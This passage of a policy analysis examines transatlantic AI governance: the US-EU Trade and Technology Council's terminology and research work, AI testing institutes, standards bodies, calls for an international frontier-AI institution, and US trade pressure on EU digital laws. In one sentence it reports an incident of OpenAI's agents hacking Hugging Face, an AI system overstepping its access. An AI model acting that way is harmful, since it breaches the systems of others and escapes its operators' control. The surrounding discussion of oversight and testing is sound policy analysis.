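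The first results came quickly. By the Council's fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, in May 2023, the three expert groups existed and had produced a list of 65 terms and a map of each side's work on standards, according to CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden*. There is less evidence of progress on the shared repository and the tracker, which were more ambitious. The roadmap only announces an intention to build the repository, although Jeanmaire wrote in January 2023 that the roadmap had launched it. When ministers reviewed their AI work in Leuven 16 months after the roadmap, they reported progress on the terms and mentioned neither the repository nor the tracker.

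Omaar had called cooperation on standards the "litmus test" of whether the Council could deliver, partly because Europe had been shutting experts from foreign companies out of its standards work. On AI, the Council mapped standards but did not announce a joint one. It did better with electric vehicles, where the Leuven statement, published by USTR, credits it with helping to bring about commonly recognised international standards for charging heavy trucks. A charging plug is an easier subject than AI because it either fits the truck or doesn't, manufacturers on both sides gain from a single design, and neither legislature has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

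### The shared list of terms

Experts compiled the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* by comparing a European and an American definition of each term, then choosing one, combining them or writing their own. For "safety", they adopted wording from an international standard, by which an AI system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. They said they were not aiming for complete harmonisation and that the two legal systems might sometimes need different definitions.

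They agreed on definitions of terms such as "big data" and "classifier", but set aside 41 others as "pending" because legislators or other institutions were still working on them. The pending terms included "risk", "harm", "incident", "misuse", "developer", "foundation models" and "artificial intelligence". A developer therefore could not use the list to find out whether the same event would count as an incident in both Brussels and Sacramento.

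This weakens the argument from timing. Supporters wanted officials to align terms before the laws were final, but the officials left out many of the terms that the laws were about to define, to avoid interfering. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) had warned that early agreement could pre-empt legislators. If officials defined "bias" too narrowly, for example, they might miss kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses. The objection is serious because nobody elected the experts who wrote the list. But it leaves a trade forum with an awkward choice. It can try to influence a definition while a parliament is debating it, and be accused of going around the parliament, or wait until the law is finished and ask for an amendment.

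The experts revised the list for the Leuven meeting after receiving 34 public contributions in late 2023 and discarding comments about pending terms. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* amends 24 definitions and adds 13 terms. Four of the added terms had been pending, namely "AI system", "training data", "deep fake" and the life cycle of an AI system. The experts based these four on the AI Act or on work by the OECD, so here the Council's list followed law and existing international work. The additions still did not include "risk", "harm" or "incident", although the AI Act text that the European Parliament had just approved defined both "risk" and "serious incident".

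Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. But there were only 34 contributions, so the lack of comments could equally mean that few people thought those terms mattered.

### Joint research and the 2024 dialogue

On 27 January 2023 the State Department and the European Commission's digital department signed an arrangement for joint AI research. The Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023) lists the fields covered as climate change, natural disasters, healthcare, energy and agriculture. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, promised "a joint development model and integrated research". A senior American official called the arrangement "the first sweeping AI agreement between the United States and Europe", according to Global Government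 Forum's *US and EU launch ‘first sweeping AI agreement’ to strengthen public services* (2023).

Science|Business reported that by April 2024 the teams had spent more than 100 hours in scientific meetings over six months. Ministers described the result as "substantial progress by defining critical milestones" in fields such as extreme weather and energy. Defining milestones is still planning, though 15 months is not long for research. The arrangement showed that scientists from the two governments could work together, but it was about using AI for public purposes and put no safety requirement on anyone.

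The dialogue that ministers announced in Leuven was more relevant to frontier AI. It connected the EU's new AI Office with the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced models. The two bodies committed to exchanging scientific information on benchmarks, potential risks and technological trends. Margrethe Vestager, who co-chaired the Council for the Commission, told reporters that the dialogue was broader than a British-American testing agreement made the same month because it also covered how to interpret each side's regulatory approach. She expected it to "lead to something much more tangible".

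The first technical meeting took place in Washington later that year. According to NIST, its three main topics were the watermarking and authentication of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, including weather modelling. Officials also discussed "key risks", but none of the main topics concerned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The choice of topics probably reflects European priorities as well as American ones. In Leuven, Vestager had said she worried mainly about harm to individuals, such as someone who is refused a mortgage because an AI system does not recognise them. That is a reasonable concern for a regulator, and much of the AI Act addresses it, but frontier safety rules are meant to solve a different problem.

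### Critics, and the defence from Russia

CEPA judged the Council's concrete results to be minimal, mostly dialogues, principles and roadmaps. One complaint was that it avoided the disputes that mattered. Washington objected to Europe's new laws on digital markets and services but, to keep relations good, did not press the point in Pittsburgh. On AI, the United States was lobbying for weaker treatment of general-purpose models in the AI Act while the Council's experts were starting on their vocabulary, according to a paper circulated in EU capitals that Jeanmaire describes. The dispute most relevant to frontier models was therefore going on outside the forum meant to bring the two sides together.

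The Council also lacked the full support of Thierry Breton, the commissioner whose department had drafted the AI Act. According to CEPA, he felt sidelined when Vestager and the trade commissioner were chosen as Europe's chairs. He refused to attend the December 2022 meeting in protest at how little time it gave to American subsidies.

Jeanmaire sees an advantage in the narrow agenda, writing that the absence of the most contentious issues from the December 2022 meeting "enabled substantial progress in AI governance". Officials can certainly write a glossary faster when they are not also arguing about subsidies. But this approach suits subjects on which neither side has much to lose, which excludes rules for the most valuable American AI companies.

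Other critics objected that the Council had no binding goals. Jeanmaire, who was sympathetic to the Council, thought its impact was "ultimately limited by its non-binding nature". CEPA wanted clearer aims, fewer working groups, one summit a year instead of two, and a permanent secretariat established in law. It also wanted the European Parliament and the US Congress to take part, and suggested that the Council work on controlling "rogue AI". These proposals would have tied the Council more closely to the institutions that write the rules and focused it more on the risks at issue here. They would also have made it less informal, and its informality had made it easy to start.

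Science|Business reported concerns that the Trade and Technology Council might duplicate the AI work of the G7, the British-led AI safety summit and the Council of Europe. The best reply is that the Trade and Technology Council was meant to supply ideas to wider bodies. In Luleå, officials began drafting a voluntary code of conduct that, according to CSIS, they might present to the G7. The G7 issued its own code that autumn, and in Leuven the Council's ministers urged developers to follow it. If the Council helped prepare that code, it deserves some credit, though developers were left with a G7 code rather than a transatlantic one.

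These complaints reflect a disagreement about what the Council was for. CEPA distinguishes "minimalists", who consider a regular channel between the two governments a success in itself, from "maximalists", who expect the channel to settle disputes. The Council did well by the minimalist standard, but the case for coordinating safety rules through a trade forum requires success closer to the maximalist one.

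The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a strong example for the Council's defenders. The United States and the EU restricted exports of advanced technology to Russia within days. Their officials already knew each other from the Council, whose working group on export controls had existed since the Pittsburgh meeting. According to CEPA, the group helped the two sides agree on bans on goods with both civilian and military uses. Defenders argue that a forum that usually seems slow and wordy can act very quickly when interests coincide.

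CEPA and Jeanmaire both add that the decisions were made outside the Council. The US government can impose export controls on its own authority, while in the EU the member governments negotiated and approved the measures. The Council helped those who already had the power to act do so at the same time. American trade officials had no equivalent power over frontier AI, because no federal statute imposed safety duties on model developers that the officials could have adjusted to match the AI Act. The Russian example suggests that if a model caused a serious incident on both sides of the Atlantic, a trade forum could help officials share information and perhaps coordinate export restrictions. It is much weaker evidence that the forum could produce a common rule on testing or audits.

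### The Council since January 2025

The Council's ministers have not met since Leuven, and it is dormant in practice, though neither side seems to have formally abolished it. The Trump administration and the Commission negotiated their 2025 trade framework without it, and USTR keeps the Leuven statement on an archived page marked as no longer updated.

Work on the roadmap also appears to have stopped, with no sign of a third edition of the terms or of the public repository. Experts had drawn several of the shared definitions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. A new edition would probably now be harder to agree on, because the shared list defines "harmful bias", "systemic bias" and "discrimination" at some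 length.

The dialogue began with the AI Safety Institute as the American partner. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the additional task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The AI Office, meanwhile, has become a regulator that can fine American companies. The two bodies may still exchange information privately, but they do not appear to have published any joint work.

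CEPA had foreseen some of this. Almost every European it interviewed worried about a second Trump administration, and CEPA urged both sides to make the Council harder to abandon. A secretariat might have kept the expert groups going for a while, but it could not have made an unwilling government take part.

### Evidence that would vindicate the defenders

The Council's supporters could still be right if its work shaped rules that outlasted it. At first sight, the definition of AI is an example. The AI Act and California's SB 53 define AI in very similar words, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The second edition of the Council's list contains nearly the same definition.

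However, the wording comes from the OECD, which the Council's experts cite as their source. The Internet Governance Project's *The New Cyber Diplomacy* (2024) likewise describes the AI Act as aligning its AI terms with the OECD's. The Council may have helped indirectly. Jeanmaire reports that Washington had pushed for a narrower definition in the AI Act and thought that talks in the Council would make a common understanding easier to reach. Drafts or testimony showing that those talks changed the American position, or the OECD's text, would make it fair to credit the Council for a definition now in force in both Europe and California.

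A shared test would be better evidence for trade forums, because it would save developers work and help both governments understand a model's dangers. Suppose the AI Office accepted a particular test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks as part of a developer's duties under the AI Act, and an American law or regulator accepted the same results. The Council's defenders would then need to show that the method came from the roadmap's expert groups or the 2024 dialogue, since the two sides could have taken it from a company, a British institute or a standards body.

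## The case for specialist and wider international bodies

Many people who want common safety rules for frontier AI think governments might do better to start with a British institute or a standards committee if either could produce a shared test just as easily. They worry that commercial disputes will disrupt safety work done in a trade forum and that trade law treats regulation mainly as an obstacle to trade. They also doubt that trade officials from two markets have the skills or the reach to coordinate such rules.

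### Safety work inside a trade bargain

The best test of the first worry comes from Britain, which negotiates separately from the EU. In September 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The two countries' AI testing bodies, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, were to develop better ways of measuring AI models, study what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff. But under its terms, the memorandum's operation depended on progress with a separate trade deal, which the two governments had announced that May.

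In December 2025 the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* reported that Washington had suspended the technology deal. American officials were frustrated by trade barriers unrelated to testing AI models, including Britain's food standards and its tax on digital services. The British government said it remained committed to the deal, but it is unclear whether the two sides have since put it fully into effect.

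The quarrel may have done little damage to the testing. The two institutes had signed their own agreement in April 2024, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The later suspension did not cancel that agreement. The institutes stood to lose the extra political backing, and perhaps the staff exchanges, that the new deal promised.

Defenders of trade forums can also argue that a government that wants lower tariffs may agree to safety cooperation it would otherwise refuse. But linking safety to trade favours whichever side needs the overall bargain less, and in 2025 that was the United States. A separate agreement between institutes offers less leverage but is also less likely to be suspended in a trade dispute.

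### Source code and the presumption against rules

Trade agreements exist to remove trade barriers, and a safety rule can be one. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers, a product rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. Safety is a legitimate aim, so governments can still set strict safety rules. Critics object that regulators must then justify those rules in terms of their effect on trade.

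They point in particular to clauses on source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer. Under Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, a government may not demand access to the source code of software owned by a person or company from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The same rule protects algorithms expressed in the code. Its purpose is reasonable, since companies fear that a government will make them hand over their code and then pass it to a local competitor.

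Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in *AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (2021), a study for Germany's consumer organisations, that the same clause could block audits of AI systems. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including through its source code. If the EU and the United States had signed a clause like Article 19.16, an American developer might cite the treaty and refuse.

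Defenders reply that the article has an exception, which lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. An AI Office evaluation of a particular model would probably qualify.

The exception fits some other kinds of oversight less well. It covers code that a company makes available to a regulatory body, so it is unclear whether it also covers code shared with private auditors. Illinois will rely on independent auditors from 2028. A standing rule requiring every developer to submit its code before release might also be too general to count as a "specific" examination.

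Much frontier safety testing doesn't need source code, because testers only have to give the model tasks and observe what it does. A model's weights also probably don't count as source code under the treaty, since they come from training rather than from a programmer. The clause matters more for security inspections and for checking that a company's safeguards work as described.

In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The EU has accepted such clauses, with its own list of exceptions, in its trade agreements with Japan and Britain. Negotiators could therefore write an exception for AI evaluators and auditors, though the critics are right that someone would have to ask for it.

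### Expertise and membership

Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities requires biologists, security researchers and engineers, and enough computing power to run the model many times. Trade ministries don't employ such people. A trade forum can bring them in, as the Trade and Technology Council did for its dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute. However, the first main topics of that dialogue did not include the gravest risks.

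Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a specialist, American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be based on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal regulator. Like FINRA, it could pay for technical staff from industry fees. However, it might depend too much on the companies it was judging, and other countries would have to trust an American-led body.

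The argument for wider membership is that the risks and developers of frontier AI are not confined to the EU and the US. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 that the risks "will not respect national borders". Uuk relays a similar warning from Virkkunen that incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are often international and likely to recur. A rule agreed between the EU and the US would also do little to constrain a Chinese developer that sold nothing in either market but let anyone download its model.

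However, each additional member makes agreement harder. The United States and the EU together have authority over most of the leading Western developers, and two parties can agree on a reporting form faster than 20 can. Others could join a narrow agreement later. The case for wider bodies therefore depends a good deal on what they have produced.

### Institutes, the G7 and standards committees

The closest thing to a specialist international body is the network of government AI institutes. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CAISI, the American institute, was still a member. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and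 British institutes had already dropped from their own names, so politics can affect a technical network too.

The network's main products are joint tests. In the first test, in late 2024, scientists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later rounds covered AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The teams learned that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. This matters for mutual recognition, because a regulator can hardly accept a foreign test score without knowing how the laboratory obtained it. But the network has no power over developers, and no regulator has to accept its results.

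The G7's contribution is a reporting framework, run by the OECD, that grew out of the code of conduct the G7 adopted in 2023. Developers answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD published the first answers in April 2025, from about 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. A developer can describe its practices once for readers in every country. However, participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. The framework gives the two sides something like shared terms, but not a common rule.

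Standards bodies come closer to the law. ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI, and the American national standards body provides its secretariat. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. Auditors can certify that a company follows it, as they have for Anthropic. Because the standard describes a management process, it works equally well in the United States and France, but it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

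The joint AI committee of Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, has been writing standards to support the AI Act. Both organisations have long-standing agreements with ISO and the IEC that allow an international standard to become a European one, so a single document could in principle serve both markets. But the Commission has found the existing international AI standards too focused on risks to organisations and not enough on risks to people's health, safety and rights. The European committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason the EU gave developers of high-risk systems more time. Its first task was to write standards for those systems rather than for frontier models.

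None of these bodies has settled the hardest question, how much risk is acceptable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to develop both shared thresholds for unacceptable risk and safety tests that would work across borders. More than two years later, a new declaration in Paris still contained no shared thresholds. Trade forums have done no better, but the wider bodies had more members and more experts, and had made a specific promise.

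### The calls for a new institution

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something stronger. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
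- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with Commission President von der Leyen, had signed the call by 22 September. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had not signed. Neither had France, Japan, India or the United Kingdom, which has one of the strongest testing institutes. The word "explore" is also cautious, since a government can explore an institution for years without founding it.

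Britain, France and Japan did sign a narrower text in November, at a meeting hosted by Macron. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control and, where appropriate, support for independent evaluation. All the signatories agreed to work towards a common framework for evaluating models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to create a public repository of tests and results. They also saw value in classifying incidents the same way.

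Much of this resembles the Trade and Technology Council's 2022 roadmap, which also promised a public repository and work on incidents. The Paris text covers loss of control and biological weapons far more directly, and the developers signed it. On incidents, the signatories made general commitments to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and they favoured strengthening existing reporting arrangements. They left open "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the European Commission nor Germany is on the published list, which is awkward if the aim is to connect the declaration to the AI Act.

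Canada has the most ambitious plan, an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had talked to his counterparts about an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Uuk reports that three civil-society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have asked EU leaders to support the board.

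The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the G20 and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. That board has no treaty and cannot compel its members, who carry out its recommendations through their own laws. A similar board for AI could start work without ratification by any parliament, but it would need national regulators with the power to act on its recommendations. The US federal government does not yet have such a regulator for frontier models.

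Carney made this argument at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed ways of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Canada's account of his meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, says the two agreed to strengthen cooperation but names no mechanism or timetable.

### Doing without Washington

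The obvious objection is that these bodies have the same problem as the trade forums, because the American government does not want common rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) notes that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate when the 21 countries published their call. In Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation as a threat to innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of AI and governments to cooperate on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). If the United States will not agree on rules with the European Union alone, it seems unlikely to agree on them with a group that also includes Kenya and China.

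The best argument for a wider body is that, unlike a two-party forum, it can keep working when one member loses interest. The Trade and Technology Council is dormant, while the institutes' network continued under British coordination. Other governments have also been making arrangements among themselves. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September von der Leyen promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

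Such work can reach American developers without the President's approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris text. The US government did not, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Voluntary signatures have limits, however, and Google and Meta did not sign.

Technical standards offer a firmer route, because state law already refers to them. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it incorporates national and international standards. If ISO and the IEC published a standard for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, a developer could write it into its California framework and would then face penalties for failing to follow it. If CEN and CENELEC adopted the same text, and the Commission accepted it under the AI Act, the developer could run one test for both California and the EU. American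 engineers would probably help write the standard, but neither Congress nor the White House would have to approve it.

This answer is much weaker for the new institution that the 21 countries want. Verification means inspecting what a developer does, and most of the leading Western developers work in the United States. An international inspector could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco without permission from the company or an American authority. The EU can make access to a model a condition of selling it in Europe, but it would then be enforcing its own law. Shared tests and standards benefit from American participation but do not need the President's signature, whereas inspections on American soil would need the agreement of some American government.

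## The case for using trade talks to cut European rules

The Trump administration also wants to use trade talks to bring American and European technology rules closer together, mainly by cutting Europe's. American officials and much of the technology industry argue that EU digital laws fall mostly on American companies, slow innovation and act as trade barriers. If the laws are trade barriers, trade officials are the right people to handle them, just as they would handle a quota on American beef.

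### The American complaint

Most of the complaint concerns two laws that have little to do with frontier AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest online platforms can use their power over competitors, for example by favouring their own services in search results. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and very large platforms to also address wider risks to their users. The law firm Steptoe describes the two laws as Washington's greatest concerns.

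The DMA falls mainly on American firms. Of the seven companies the Commission had designated under it by 2024, five were American and a sixth, Amsterdam-based Booking, had an American parent. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that backs retaliation, calls the law's thresholds "reverse-engineered". Defenders can answer that most of the largest platforms are American, so almost any threshold based on size would catch them. The list of designated companies is consistent with both explanations.

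Supporters of pressure add that patient discussion has failed. The think tank ITIF writes in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that TTIP and the Trade and Technology Council "ended in different states of failure". It also quotes US Trade Representative Greer, who said in April 2026 that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". Those discussions followed months of threats, which gives supporters some reason to think that pressure works.

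American officials have said less about the AI Act, and much of it has been general. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, TVC News reported. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, criticised Europe's over-regulation of AI on a tour of the EU in spring 2026, according to Agence Europe. The US mission to the EU made a more specific objection in a letter to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice, Bloomberg reported in April 2025. The Commission published the Code three months later with its commitments on severe risks intact.

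USTR, Greer's office, also publishes a yearly catalogue of foreign trade barriers. The industry group NetChoice (2025) praised the 2025 edition for naming the AI Act alongside the DMA. CCIA (2026), another industry group, led with digital services taxes, platform regulation, restrictions on cloud services and forced payments for news when it welcomed the next edition. The AI Act is therefore one of Washington's grievances, but it doesn't seem to be near the top.

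The charge of discrimination is also weaker against the AI Act. Its frontier duties depend mainly on the computing power used to train a model, so they can apply to France's Mistral as well as to OpenAI. The complaint about cost is more serious. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, told USTR that each of the EU laws it listed, including the AI Act, costs or is likely to cost major American technology firms over $100 million a year in direct compliance. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $100 million is 0.2%. ICLE expects much larger losses from delayed launches and reduced investment. But safety rules are meant to cause some delays. If a developer holds back a model for two months to fix a safeguard against bioweapons, the delay hurts its business but makes the model safer to release.

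### The text of August 2025

Trump and von der Leyen struck their trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The statement commits them to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but does not define the term, so Washington can call any EU digital law an unjustified barrier and the Commission can reply that the law is justified. The specific promises are modest. The EU will not introduce network usage fees, which would make services such as Netflix pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate, and neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

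In the text, the EU promised flexibility for American companies under its carbon border levy, action on American concerns about its deforestation law, and changes to its rules on how companies police their supply chains. The text does not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, even though the negotiators were willing to name other laws. This supports the Commission's insistence in mid-2025, reported by Agence Europe, that the DMA and DSA were not part of the tariff talks.

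AI appears in the paragraph on energy, where the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will try to make chip exports easier once those requirements are in place. This comes close to harmonisation, with Europe moving to the American rule. But the rule is about who gets the chips, so a company could comply fully and still train a dangerous model in Europe.

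The text does not mention AI safety. Its closest provision is a commitment to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. Since the AI Act requires developers to secure their models and the infrastructure they run on, such an agreement could in principle let an American inspector certify a data centre for the AI Office. However, the commitment appears in a paragraph about radio equipment, so the negotiators probably had connected devices in mind. Elsewhere, the two sides promise more cooperation between standards bodies and easier conformity assessment in further industries, which could extend to AI if both governments wanted.

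### Tariffs, fines and Section 301

Washington soon asked for more than the text contained. In Brussels in November 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said he wanted the EU to find a "balanced approach" to its digital rules. The two sides would then "handle the steel and aluminium issues", Euronews (2025) reported. American tariffs on those metals stood at 50%. According to Steptoe, the EU saw linking the tariffs to its digital rules as a breach of the Turnberry truce.

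Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that in December USTR named European companies, including SAP, DHL and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, could therefore have lost American business in a dispute mostly about online platforms. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that European rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to LexisNexis.

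The legal tool behind these threats is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). USTR opens an investigation, consults the foreign government and hears from companies and the public. It then decides, normally within a year, whether the practice qualifies and what to do about it. After the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's earlier tariffs (St. Louis, 2026, *Trump’s Updated “Special Book*), Section 301 became more important to the administration.

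Europe meanwhile carried out the tariff part of the deal. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the main regulation by 440 votes to 151 on 16 June 2026. The regulation ends the remaining European duties on American industrial goods and expires at the end of 2029 unless the EU extends it. According to *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (EUbusiness, 2026), the EU can suspend its concessions if the United States breaks its commitments or disrupts trade through discriminatory measures. American exporters could therefore lose their access if the United States imposed a new tariff over the AI Act. *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (Reuters, 2026) reports that USTR had complained in May that Brussels still had to deal with non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters.

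The truce weakened in July, when the Commission fined Google nearly $1 billion. Greer called the fine the latest step in "an increasingly aggressive approach" to American technology firms in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). DW reported that Trump threatened a Section 301 case and "a substantial TARIFF". In August the dispute moved to supply chains. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU had already narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from businesses, but the United States said this did not go far enough. The United States also accused the EU of helping China evade tariffs.

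USTR does not appear to have formally opened a Section 301 case against the EU's digital rules since Trump's threat. It has used the procedure against Europeans over other matters, including in a case it opened in June about what Germany pays for medicines. *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, from a trade analyst's newsletter (Lowe, 2026), describes existing tariffs based on a forced-labour case, with one on industrial overcapacity to come. Lowe expects more threats and duties, possibly against the EU.

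A Section 301 case against the AI Act's frontier duties would be awkward for USTR because California also requires the largest developers to assess severe risks, secure their models and report incidents. USTR would have to call the EU's requirements unreasonable while similar ones were law in an American state. It could try to distinguish the EU's rules by attacking the Commission's power to fine developers or recall their models, which California's officials lack. The first large fine on an American AI developer would probably test that argument.

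### Whether the AI Act was for sale

In July, Regnier, speaking for the Commission, said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That month the European Commission (2026) welcomed the European Parliament's call for the EU to remain sovereign in enforcing its digital laws. This position is easy to defend, since elected legislators passed these laws to protect Europeans, and a company that broke one should not escape a fine because steelmakers want a lower tariff. Some smaller European firms agree. Their association, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, urged the Commission in *EU-US tech talks* not to let the talks weaken or delay enforcement.

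The 2025 statement makes the Commission's position look less absolute, since the EU did promise Washington changes to some of its laws. But the effect of American pressure is hard to isolate. One promise was to propose changes to a common liability regime for companies that fail to check their supply chains. The Commission had already proposed dropping that regime in February 2025, six months earlier, so it may have offered the Americans a concession it had already made to European businesses.

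The same difficulty arises with the simplification of the AI Act, which mainly gave developers of high-risk systems more time. Some evidence suggests American influence. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing a senior EU official, that Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. The Commission proposed the changes that month, five days before Lutnick and Greer arrived in Brussels. Trump had already shown with Canada that pressure could work. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and Canada abandoned the tax.

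But European businesses had also asked for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The technical standards that companies needed were late. According to Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal*, Virkkunen was already considering changes to help small businesses and innovation when she refused to soften technology laws for a tariff deal. She gave a similar reason in September 2026, when she told Axios (2026) that the EU needed to make things "easier, simpler, faster" for businesses.

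The content of the law also gives little sign that American pressure shaped the rules for frontier models. An American negotiator who could choose what to cut would surely have targeted the fines, the frontier duties or the Code of Practice. The EU kept the fines and frontier duties as they were, left the Code in use and gave the AI Office more to supervise. American pressure may still have made delay more attractive to officials who already wanted it.

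### Pax Silica and the San Francisco declaration

Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, is a different kind of bargain because Washington offers its partners membership as well as threatening them with tariffs. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and its main declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Helberg, who runs it, has been open about its commercial aim, saying in a talk published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default".

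The proposal to join Pax Silica divided the EU. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe, while Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed on their own. Critics worried about Europe's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. According to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, the Commission consulted the State Department and confirmed that the non-binding declaration would not affect how the EU makes decisions. Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official signed it in late June with a mandate from the member governments.

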